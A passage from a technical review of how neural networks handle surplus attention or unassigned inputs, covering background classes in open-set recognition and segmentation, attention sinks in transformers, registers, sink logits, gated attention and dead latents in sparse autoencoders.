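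Vaze and colleagues' argument is weaker against background classes, because they compared only methods that train without background examples. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that training with a background class outperformed ordinary training. A good ordinary classifier with a threshold seems the sensible choice when no relevant background examples exist, and a strong baseline when they do. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) similarly found ordinary classifiers competitive at recognising actions in video from a few examples.

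Neither approach has solved the problem. Vaze and colleagues got an AUROC of 78.7% on ImageNet when the unknown classes were distant from the known ones, and 72.8% when they were close. Results also vary with the data. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), the best AUROC was 97.8% on Swedish animals and 94.2% on African ones, but the scores of PostMax, one of the rules that use feature length, differed by 13.6 points between the two datasets.

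### Unlabelled objects in the background

Object detectors usually propose regions of an image and then classify each region. During training, regions with no labelled object become examples of background. If annotators marked cars and pedestrians but not deer, every deer in the training images trains the detector to treat deer as background. This may not matter while only cars and pedestrians are of interest, but it makes it harder to add deer as a class later.

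Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, has the same problem. In *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020) studied models that learn classes in stages, with annotations at each stage covering only the new classes. If a model learns "person" first and "car" second, the first-stage annotations mark cars as background and the second-stage annotations mark people as background. The researchers describe this as a semantic shift of the background class, or background shift. Networks already tend to forget old classes when they train only on new ones, and background shift makes this worse by training the network to label the old classes as background.

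Their remedy treats the background label as uncertain. When an annotation reads "background", the loss uses the combined probability of background and all the old classes:

$$-\log\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old classes and background}} q(k)$$

Suppose the model gives a pixel of a person's coat 0.90 for "person", 0.05 for "background" and 0.05 for "car". The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0, which pushes the model strongly away from the right answer. The revised loss is $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05, which changes the model very little.

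They made a matching correction to distillation, a technique that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's. The old model may have labeled the new classes as background, so they compared its background probability with the new model's combined probability for background and the new classes. Finally, they started each new class from a copy of the old background classifier and divided the background probability equally among background and the new classes. This is a better starting point than random weights because the old model probably assigned the new objects to the background.

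They tested the method on Pascal-VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. The model first learned 15 classes together, then learned plant, sheep, sofa, train and TV monitor one at a time. The scores below come from the more realistic of their two set-ups, in which images may also contain objects that the model has yet to learn. Each score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the area that either covers, averaged over classes.

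| Training method | First 15 classes | Last 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| New annotations only | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| With the revised loss | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| With revised distillation as well | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| With the new starting weights as well | 35.1 | 13.5 |
| All 20 classes learned together | 79.1 | 72.6 |

Ordinary distillation is already meant to prevent forgetting, so the improvement from 1.0 to 35.1 on the first 15 classes comes from handling the background differently. Even so, the full method scored less than half of what the model scored when it learned all the classes together. The number of stages matters a good deal, since the same method scored 75.5 on the first 15 classes and 49.4 on the rest when the last five arrived together.

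Open-world object detection is the related task of finding objects that have no label and marking them "unknown" instead of leaving them in the background. Recent methods include those in *NEST* (2026) and *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026). The "unknown" label is itself a catch-all, and Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, argue that it discards too much information, since a self-driving car should yield to an unknown animal but steer around unknown debris. Their detector assigns unknown objects to broad categories such as animals and debris. It also found more of the unknown objects than earlier detectors, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes.

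## Attention sinks in trained transformers

Designers give an object detector its background class, but standard transformers have no built-in place for unneeded attention, and most develop one during training. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads. That token is often a start marker, identical in every text, so it carries no information about the text that follows.

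### Early observations

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, showed something similar. Its input begins with a classification token and has a separator token after each segment of text, and neither represents a word. According to Su and colleagues, attention heads in BERT's early layers often attend to the classification token, those in the middle layers to the separator, and those in the deep layers to full stops.

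The term "attention sink" comes from work on StreamingLLM, a method for running language models on very long inputs. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A sliding window saves memory by keeping only the most recent ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that this works until the first few tokens drop out of the window, when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, jumps by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones is enough to bring perplexity back down. One of the researchers writes on the MIT HAN Lab website that the discovery began with a summer 2023 internship at Meta, where the task was to make a model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on.

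So the models depended on tokens with almost no content. The likeliest reason lies in the softmax.

### The softmax arithmetic

Suppose an attention head matches closing brackets to opening ones, and the text has no brackets. Each of the 999 tokens it can attend to is irrelevant and has a logit of 0. The attention weights must still sum to one, so each token gets a weight of 1/999, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream. If those vectors have length 1 and point in similar directions, their average also has a length close to 1, even though there were no brackets to match.

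Now add one more token, a sink, with a logit of 10. Its weight is

$$A_{\text{sink}}=\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999}=\frac{22{,}026}{23{,}025}\approx 0.96$$

and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 4%. What the head adds now depends mainly on the sink's value vector. If that vector has length 0.02, the sink contributes about 0.02 and the others at most 0.04, so the head adds at most about 0.06. But if the sink's value has length 1, the head adds a vector about as long as any it could produce. It also adds almost the same vector at every position where the logits look like this.

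There are two accounts of what attention sinks are for, and the attention weights are identical under both. On the no-operation account, a sink lets a head do nothing when it has nothing to add. On the broadcast account, a sink distributes shared information to many positions at once.

The requirement that attention weights sum to one seems to be a large part of why attention sinks form. When researchers trained language models of up to a billion parameters without this requirement, no sinks emerged.

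### Telling the two accounts apart

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out what each account predicts about values and updates. Suppose a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention from certain queries, the head's output for those queries is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

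$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

In the example above, ε is 0.043, δ is 0.06 and $V_{\max}$ is 1, so the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 0.11. A head could also produce a small output if the other tokens' values cancelled a long sink value. The bound rules this out when attention is concentrated on the sink, because the other tokens then have too little weight to cancel it.

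A broadcast sink should instead have a value vector of ordinary length, and the updates at different positions should all be close to multiples of that vector. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank of the updates, which equals one when the updates are all exact multiples of the same vector.

They first trained small transformers on two artificial tasks, each designed to require one of the mechanisms. In the no-operation task, a single attention head processed 32 vectors. It had to add nothing to some of them and erase the rest. The first position held a fixed token, and training determined how the head used it. After training, vectors that needed no update gave this token 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. The token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary one.

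Fesser and colleagues then changed either the sink's value or the attention to it. Setting the value to zero left the model's mean squared error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500, so the attention to the sink was strong enough to produce a large update, but the sink's original value contributed almost nothing. Blocking attention to the sink raised the error to 0.144 because the head then had to mix in other tokens.

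In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one particular vector in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it at every position. Both layers learned to give more than 90% of their attention to the chosen vector. The most informative test replaced the chosen vector's value with one from a different sequence. In the second layer, this swap made the model broadcast the other sequence's content. The error measured against the other sequence's answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23, whereas the same swap in the first layer reduced it only to 1.87. Yet setting the value to zero did more damage in the first layer (an error of 4.37) than in the second (3.07). Someone relying on this ablation alone would probably have picked the wrong layer as the source of the broadcast.

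### Sinks in image models

These tasks only show what the two mechanisms look like, because a model could hardly solve them any other way. Fesser and colleagues therefore applied the same measurements to pretrained image models, including Meta's DINOv2, and found both mechanisms in the same model. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and updates with a stable rank near one. Sinks were also concentrated in particular heads, with some heads having one for nearly 80% of images and neighbouring heads never having one.

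Interventions supported the classification. For sinks with short values, setting the value to zero or replacing it with the sink's value from another image had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary value was disruptive. For sinks with long values, setting the value to zero substantially changed the model's final representations.

But a value taken from another image's sink did much less damage than an ordinary one. This suggests that, in the heads tested, the "broadcast" was largely the same for every image, more like a constant that the head adds when needed than information about the image. This considerably weakens the broadcast account, at least the version in which sinks distribute information about the input.

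This result also seems slightly at odds with Darcet and colleagues' finding that background patches in such models hold information about the whole image. Both can be true, because probes read the whole vector stored at a patch, whereas an attention head passes on only what its value matrix extracts, which may leave out the image-specific part. Other heads, or a classifier reading the patch directly, could still use that part.

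The number of sinks of each kind depends on how strictly a sink is defined. Fesser and colleagues trained an image model and counted a sink whenever at least 90% of the queries in a head put at least half their attention on the same token. On average, each image had 0.25 no-operation sinks and 0.09 broadcast sinks across several hundred heads. When they required all the queries to meet this threshold, both averages fell to 0.02.

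### Contributions in language models

A related measure exists for language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of token *j* to an attention output $o_i$ as

$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the token's value after the head's output matrix. The contributions sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative. A token scores high only if it gets attention, has a long value and pushes in the direction of the final output.

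To check the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the tokens it ranked highest or lowest from four language models and measured how much the models' predictions worsened. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. They excluded sinks because deleting them does disproportionate damage. The result therefore concerns ordinary tokens, but it is a good reason not to assume that attention maps show which tokens matter.

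Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B gets a large share of the attention but contributes very little to the output in the heads they plotted. Its value vector also tends to point away from those of other tokens. Suppose a sink with 90% of the attention has a value vector of length 0.05, and the other tokens together contribute a vector of length 0.1. If the sink's vector points in exactly the opposite direction, it subtracts 0.045, and the length of the head's output falls from 0.1 to 0.055. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information rather than just absorbing spare attention.

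This perhaps refines the no-operation account rather than offering an alternative to it. The small amounts of attention that irrelevant tokens still receive can add up, and a sink that counteracts them keeps the head closer to doing nothing.

### Massive activations

To become a sink, a token needs a key that matches the queries from nearly every position. Sink tokens have unusual residual-stream vectors that help with this. Gu, Pang and colleagues note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that these vectors are much longer than those at other tokens. The extra length comes from a few coordinates with very large values, called massive activations, which hardly vary with the input.

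Fesser and colleagues show how these can produce a high logit. In a simplified head with one triggering feature, the sink's logit is

$$\frac{\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\gamma_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the feature at position *i*, σ is how strongly the query and key matrices amplify it, $\gamma_s$ is the length of the sink's vector and $d_h$ is the size of the head. Training can raise the logit by increasing either σ or $\gamma_s$, and a massive activation does the latter. In practice, most transformers rescale the stream vector before each layer reads it. A few huge coordinates then mostly fix the vector's direction, so the sink presents nearly the same key whatever the rest of the vector contains.

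A token's residual stream vector can have a large norm even when its value vector has a small one. The key and value matrices are separate, so the massive coordinates can strongly affect the key while barely affecting the value.

### The circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of how a sink forms. It traces the first-token sink in the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to three components.

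The first component is the query bias. GPT-2 computes queries as $q_i=W_Qx_i+b_Q$, where $b_Q$ is a learned constant. When the head multiplies a query by a key, one of the resulting terms is

$$b_Q\cdot W_Kx_j$$

which depends on the token at position *j* but not on the token that is looking. If this term is large for some token, that token gets extra attention from everywhere.

The second component is the first-layer MLP. GPT-2 marks word order by adding a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and this MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with three coordinates that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The third component is the key projection $W_K$ in later layers. It responds to those three coordinates, so the key it produces from the position 1 signal lines up with the query bias, while the keys for other positions point away from it.

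Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3% |
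| Swap the MLP's position signals for positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
| Zero the key projection at the three massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero it at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

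The controls provide the most convincing evidence. Erasing the first token's identity made no difference, so the sink in GPT-2 depends on the token's position, not its identity. Swapping the raw position vectors in the MLP's output also had no effect, while swapping the processed signals removed the sink from position 1. This is good evidence that later layers rely on position information after the MLP has processed it.

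Parts of the model outside this circuit must also contribute, because nearly half of the attention remained without the query bias and about two thirds remained after the change to the key projection. The effect of skipping every MLP is hard to interpret because it disrupts much else in the model.

Other models must form their sinks differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many have no query bias, and that sinks also appear in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without position encodings. Training apparently builds a sink from whatever parts are available. This suggests that sinks are useful for something, but the GPT-2 study makes no claim about what. In *What Are You Sinking?*, Ruscio et al. (2025) offer a third proposal. They argue that sinks emerge very early in training as reference points for a stable coordinate system, and that the kind of reference point depends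 on the position encoding. This could be true alongside either of the other accounts.

### What the first token can carry

In a language model that processes text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself in every layer. If it is always the same start marker, its keys and values are the same for every prompt, so it cannot pass on information about the text.

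The share of attention a head gives the start marker varies by position. It may be 99% at one position and 20% at another, and that difference shows where the head is active. Deleting the first column of an attention map because it only shows a sink would lose this information.

Sinks later in the prompt are less restricted because they can gather information from everything before them. They often fall on punctuation, such as a full stop. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues) describes a class of sinks that arise in the middle layers and draw less attention than the familiar ones. If sinks in language models carry content, these later ones are more likely to do so.

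### Catch, tag, release

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks label groups of tokens. In their account, a run of tokens attends to a sink. The head adds the sink's value vector to each token's residual stream as a shared tag, which deeper layers can use to identify those tokens.

They illustrate this with the task of averaging only the numbers that come after a separator. Take the sequence 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, where the answer is 4. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. Numbers start with a tag of −1, and the separator starts with a large negative tag, say −100. The first attention layer subtracts from each token's tag the tag of whatever it attends to:

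- The 4 and the 9 come before the separator and cannot see it. They attend to tokens with a tag of −1, so their own tags rise to 0.
- The separator attends to itself, and its tag also becomes 0.
- The 2 and the 6 attend almost entirely to the separator, so their tags rise to 99.

The second layer attends only to tokens with large tags and averages their numbers, which gives 4. In this example the separator has no number and receives nearly all the attention from the tokens after it. The model needs the separator to select the right numbers to average, even though it looks like a useless sink.

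Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with particular weights can compute an average. They say this proves that simple tasks like averaging require this mechanism, but the theorem does not rule out other solutions. The abstract of the revised version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), claims only that the mechanism can solve the problem and emerges when a model trains on it.

In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, one head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs formed two groups according to which sink each token attended to. This is expected from the softmax arithmetic, since tokens that attend mainly to the same sink receive nearly the same vector. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17, which is more interesting. But tokens that share a sink may also come from the same part of the prompt, and so resemble each other for other reasons.

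Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of deleting half of the model's weights. OATS, which keeps a low-rank part of each weight matrix (a part that acts along only a few directions), preserved the sinks. The other two, Wanda and SparseGPT, lost some of them. Without worked examples in the prompt, the three compressed models scored about equally on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model began to outscore the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve.

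We would expect this if sinks help a model keep the examples apart. But OATS changes how the whole model is compressed, so its advantage could come from something else it preserves. In a more targeted test, Zhang and colleagues removed only the low-rank part of the attention matrices in one layer, and the sinks there disappeared. They do not report how this affected the exam scores, which would have been a better test of the tagging account.

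The revised version adds that probes can read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. If this holds up, it is the clearest case of a sink carrying content that an analyst would want to see. But a probe alone cannot show that the model uses this content.

### Replies from the no-operation side

Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that the no-operation account is right about the first token and that tagging describes the later, prompt-dependent sinks, so the two accounts conflict less directly than they may seem to.

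Some findings suggest that sinks outside the first position are disposable. *RefAM* (2025) studies a method that takes a phrase and outlines the matching object in an image. Of the sinks it found, 77% were stop words, and removing them did not hurt performance. Their value vectors were only about a quarter shorter than those of content words (95.5 against 126.3). By value length alone, they would look more like broadcast sinks than no-operation sinks, so a long value is not enough to show that a sink matters for a task.

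Evidence that sinks do matter can also be ambiguous. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) set the largest coordinate of the sinks' keys to zero in two models that process sound and video. The sinks then got much less attention, and the models did worse on two benchmarks. The paper concludes that the keys carry functional information. But suppressing a sink that does nothing would have the same effect, because the heads would have to attend to something else. In Fesser and colleagues' no-operation task, blocking attention to a nearly empty sink made the error almost eight times as large.

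*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Its inputs are sink scores computed from attention maps alone, without the value vectors. The classifier still relies most on sinks whose value vectors are long, which are the sinks that can change what the model computes. This result is harder to fit with the view that sinks are purely no-operations, but it is only a correlation and does not show what those sinks add to the residual stream.

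## Registers, sink logits and gates built to replace attention sinks

Attention sinks make attention maps confusing and also cause practical problems. According to Su and colleagues, the extreme values that accompany sinks can make training unstable and stop a model from running well on low-precision numbers. Designers have therefore tried to find better ways to handle surplus attention, such as adding an extra token, an extra term in the softmax, or a gate that shuts off a head's output.

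### Registers in image models

Darcet and colleagues designed registers to take over from outlier patches, which are background patches with unusually long vectors that hold information about the whole image instead of their own small part of it. Adding a few trainable registers removed the long vectors in all three model families they tried: DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images), OpenCLIP (trained on images with text) and DeiT-III (trained on labelled images).

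Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, although the original paper had associated them with models of more than 300 million parameters. They found none in the two smallest DINOv2 models or in the older DINO. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, they found that some patches attract a great deal of attention without having unusually long vectors. The original paper had treated these two properties as the same, but a search based on vector length would miss these patches.

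They then trained classifiers to name the main object in an image from a single token. They counted the longest 2% of patch vectors as outliers. The last column gives the accuracy from the classification token, an extra token that image models use as a summary. Swin and PVT have no such token, so their figures come from the average of all patches.

| Model | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Summary |
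|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-S (no real outliers) | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

The first three models fit the original account. In Swin and PVT, which process the image in stages, the pattern nearly disappears or reverses. In PVT, a classifier could also identify an outlier's position in the image with 100% accuracy, compared with 38% for ordinary patches. Even among the standard models, outliers clearly lose position information only in DINOv2-G, where accuracy was 7.6% for outliers and 45.5% for other patches. In OpenCLIP-B, both were below 10%.

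Registers cleaned up the attention maps of DINOv2. All four sizes of the model were also 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate with registers, but each comparison is between two separately trained models, so such small gains could be chance. Fesser and colleagues trained another image model three times with registers and three times without. Classification accuracy hardly differed (69.3% and 69.4%), but the overlap score for segmentation on Pascal-VOC was 49.9% with registers and 43.8% without. It makes sense that registers would help segmentation most, because it depends on every patch describing its own part of the image.

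Some recent designs include registers by default. The models in *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) encode relative position by rotating queries and keys, and registers without rotation favoured some patches over others. In the largest model tested, these registers lowered accuracy from 84.61% to 84.37%, while registers with their own rotation raised it to 84.86%.

### Adding registers to a finished model

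Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the neurons that produce the outliers. In a version of OpenCLIP, outliers first appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier patches. To find these "register neurons" automatically, they averaged every neuron's activation over the outlier patches of many images and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages.

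They could then move the outliers by copying each register neuron's highest activation to the patches they chose and setting its activation to zero everywhere else. This worked even when the chosen patches formed the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

A "test-time register" is an extra token, initially all zeros, that receives the outliers in this way. It requires no training. In DINOv2, it raised the success rate of a method for locating objects from 32% to 54% on one dataset, close to the 56% of a model trained with registers. In OpenCLIP, the success rate barely changed. But when Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy at naming objects fell by about 20%. The model evidently depends on having an outlier, which can be in the extra token instead of the image.

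Moving an outlier onto a patch also destroys the information in that patch. Writing the wrong word on an object can fool CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces. Such attacks succeeded on 50.5% of about 1,000 images. Moving the outliers onto the text cut the success rate to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%).

Jiang and colleagues point out that correlating neurons' activity with image content cannot reveal register neurons, because their role does not depend on that content. An analyst who labels neurons by the images that activate them might well call these "plain background detectors" and stop investigating them.

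In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) added registers to an existing model with a small amount of extra training. They shifted and flipped each image many times and ran the versions through the frozen model. The artifacts do not move with the objects, so realigning and averaging the outputs mostly removes them. They then trained a copy of the model with registers to reproduce the averages. Its mean segmentation score over eight benchmarks was 41.9%, compared with 32.2% for the method it started from. Some of this gain may come from the averaging rather than the registers. They also found artifact patches with unusually short vectors, which a threshold on length would also miss.

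### What registers store

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the object in an image from a single DINOv2 token. Accuracy was 73.3% for a central patch, 84.5% for an outlier patch, 83.1% for a trained register and 85.6% for the classification token. A test-time register also reached 84.5%, although it started as zeros in a model trained without registers. Information about the whole image therefore seems to move with the outlier into the register.

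There is much less evidence that the model needs this information. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the classification token and the average patch, with and without the registers. Adding the registers changed accuracy from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base-sized DINOv2 and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one, so they contributed almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the image encoder of a vision-language model but did not pass it to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, so the language model either did not need any information the register held or could get it from the patches.

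The values that attention heads read from registers support the same conclusion. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in DINOv2-G took over most of the attention that had gone to patches and the classification token. Most of these register sinks had very short value vectors, as no-operation sinks do, and a smaller group looked like broadcast sinks. In models of this kind, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had made little difference. Most likely, registers mainly let attention heads do nothing or fetch a constant, and also hold a summary of the image. Most of this evidence concerns object categories, which are a small part of what a register could contain.

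*YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence that registers keep the gist of an image without its details. To reduce hallucinations in vision-language models, the method computes the next word's logits twice, once normally and once with registers in place of the image patches from a middle layer onwards. It then subtracts a multiple of the second set from the first, which penalises words that seem plausible without the details of the image. A hallucination score for captions (lower is better) was 19.7 with registers in the second computation, 21.7 with no image and 25.0 with randomly selected patches. The advantage of registers over no image is small.

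Designers can also deliberately use registers to carry information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs scenes from several images. The model adds registers to every image, uses them to exchange information between images, and keeps them for later tasks instead of discarding them. Such registers are hardly catch-alls, and an analyst who skipped them because of their name would miss the main way the model passes information between images.

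### Sink logits

A simpler remedy changes the softmax itself. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the logit for attention from position *i* to position *j*, the new weight is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{j'}e^{\ell_{ij'}}}$$

The constant *b*, called a sink logit, lets the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and the remaining weight adds nothing to the output. It is the same device as the fixed "none of the above" term in a classifier.

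The fixed form sets *b* to zero, which adds 1 to the denominator. Evan Miller proposed it in a 2023 essay, *Attention Is Off By One*, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites. Adding 1 has little effect by itself, since a head with 999 irrelevant tokens at logits of 0 would still give them 999/1,000 of its attention. To reduce their total to 4%, the head would have to lower all those logits to −10. With a *b* of 10, it could leave them at 0 and get the same result. With a learned *b*, the queries and keys therefore don't have to produce strongly negative logits for every irrelevant token.

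OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the learned form, with a separate *b* for each head. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model includes the extra logit in the softmax, then discards the sink's share without rescaling the rest. The sink logit is the same for every input and has no value vector, so it cannot store information about the text. Its share of the attention varies with the input, however, and an analyst can use it as a direct measure of how much a head abstains.

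*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model still has first-token sinks, particularly in its middle layers, even though it has sink logits. The paper's hypothesis is that a sink logit lets a head add nothing but doesn't let it add a constant vector, so the model still uses the first token to add one. An earlier design with a learned key and a learned value would allow both. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on gpt-oss, for example by giving it a learned value and checking whether the first-token sink disappears, but the hypothesis fits the near-constant broadcast sinks in image models.

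The extra term also changes what happens when someone edits attention. In an ordinary head, lowering every logit by 2 has no effect. But if a head gives half its attention to a sink logit, lowering the logits of all the real tokens by 2 cuts their combined share from 50% to 12%. *Heads of Security* added trainable gates to gpt-oss as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It gated the sink logit too, so that a uniform change would still cancel out.

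### Gated attention

A gate leaves the softmax alone and acts on its result. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output *Y* by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here *X* is the rescaled stream vector at the attending position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When a head has nothing useful to add, gate values near 0 can suppress its output, regardless of which positions it attended to.

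They compared many versions of the gate in a language model with 15 billion parameters. In the table, "largest activation" is the largest value in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On every entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
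| On the values, before they are combined | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row cannot close, and it leaves the first-token sink almost intact, as the no-operation account would predict. It still gives almost half of the improvement in perplexity, so much of the benefit of gating does not come from removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this benefit to the extra nonlinearity. The gate on the values removes most of the massive activations, but the first token still gets 30% of the attention, so sinks can exist without them.

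The best gate raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads improved perplexity much less, to 5.953. The gains were also smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for longer, where MMLU rose from 59.1% to 59.6%.

Gates made the largest difference on texts longer than those used in training. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the smaller model scored 79.8% with gates and 79.5% without on a long-context test at that length. Qiu and colleagues then extended both versions to 128,000 tokens by altering the position encoding, without further training. The gated model scored 58.8% at the new length and the ordinary one 31.7%. They suggest that sinks adapt badly to the altered encoding but offer no theoretical explanation.

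Gates seem to replace only one of the two kinds of sink, the no-operation kind. When Fesser and colleagues added the same gate to an image model, no-operation sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The rise appears under both of their definitions of a sink, but the fall appears only under the looser one. Broadcast sinks were still rare after the rise, at about 1% of the 368 heads they checked.

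They interpret the rise as shared communication moving into sinks. Part of the rise may have a more mundane explanation. They classified sinks by the length of the value vector, but the gate acts after the values. If a gate can silence a head, there is no longer any training pressure to keep the sink's value vector short. Some of the new "broadcast" sinks might therefore broadcast nothing. Checking this would require measuring the output after the gate.

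Fesser and colleagues also built a "global pathway" to replace broadcasting through attention. It combines all the tokens into one vector and adds that vector at every position. On their artificial broadcast task, the model largely kept broadcasting through attention even with this pathway available, and one position still received 91% of the second layer's attention. That share fell to 6% only after they penalised attention updates for containing a part common to all positions.

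In the image model, the penalised pathway reduced the gated model's broadcast sinks from 3.80 to 0.53 per image. Accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 60.2% for the original. Without the gate, the pathway and penalty cut accuracy to 54.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, and some models started from different settings, so only the large differences are useful evidence.

Gating makes attention maps harder to interpret, but the gate's values show directly how much of a head's output gets through. In a model without gates, heavy attention to the first token often means the head is idle. A gated head may be idle while its attention map shows a plausible pattern over content words, so the map is misleading unless the analyst also checks the gate.

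Gates also make a model's weights harder to analyze. In an ordinary head, nothing nonlinear separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so an analyst can multiply them into a single matrix that describes what the head does with any token it attends to. With a gate on every entry, this combined matrix changes with the position doing the attending. A gate with one number per head only rescales the matrix, and in the 15-billion-parameter model its perplexity was only 0.03 higher than the full version's.

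## Dead and dense latents in sparse autoencoders

Researchers hope that each latent in an SAE will fire rarely and stand for something recognisable. Dense latents fire too often to fit this description, and dead latents never fire on the sample of tokens used to check them. Many researchers regarded both as defects of training, which seems mostly right for dead latents but probably wrong for a good share of the dense ones.

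### How latents die

An SAE's encoder gives every latent a score for each input, and negative scores become zero. When a latent outputs zero, its dictionary direction adds nothing to the reconstruction, and slightly changing its encoder weights still gives zero. Small changes to the direction or the weights therefore don't affect the loss, so training doesn't update them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore describes a latent that outputs zero on every input as stuck.

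That paper's title points to one possible cause, the massive activations that often accompany attention sinks. A single coordinate with a massive activation can determine a latent's score almost by itself. If the latent starts training with a negative weight on that coordinate, its score may be negative for every token.

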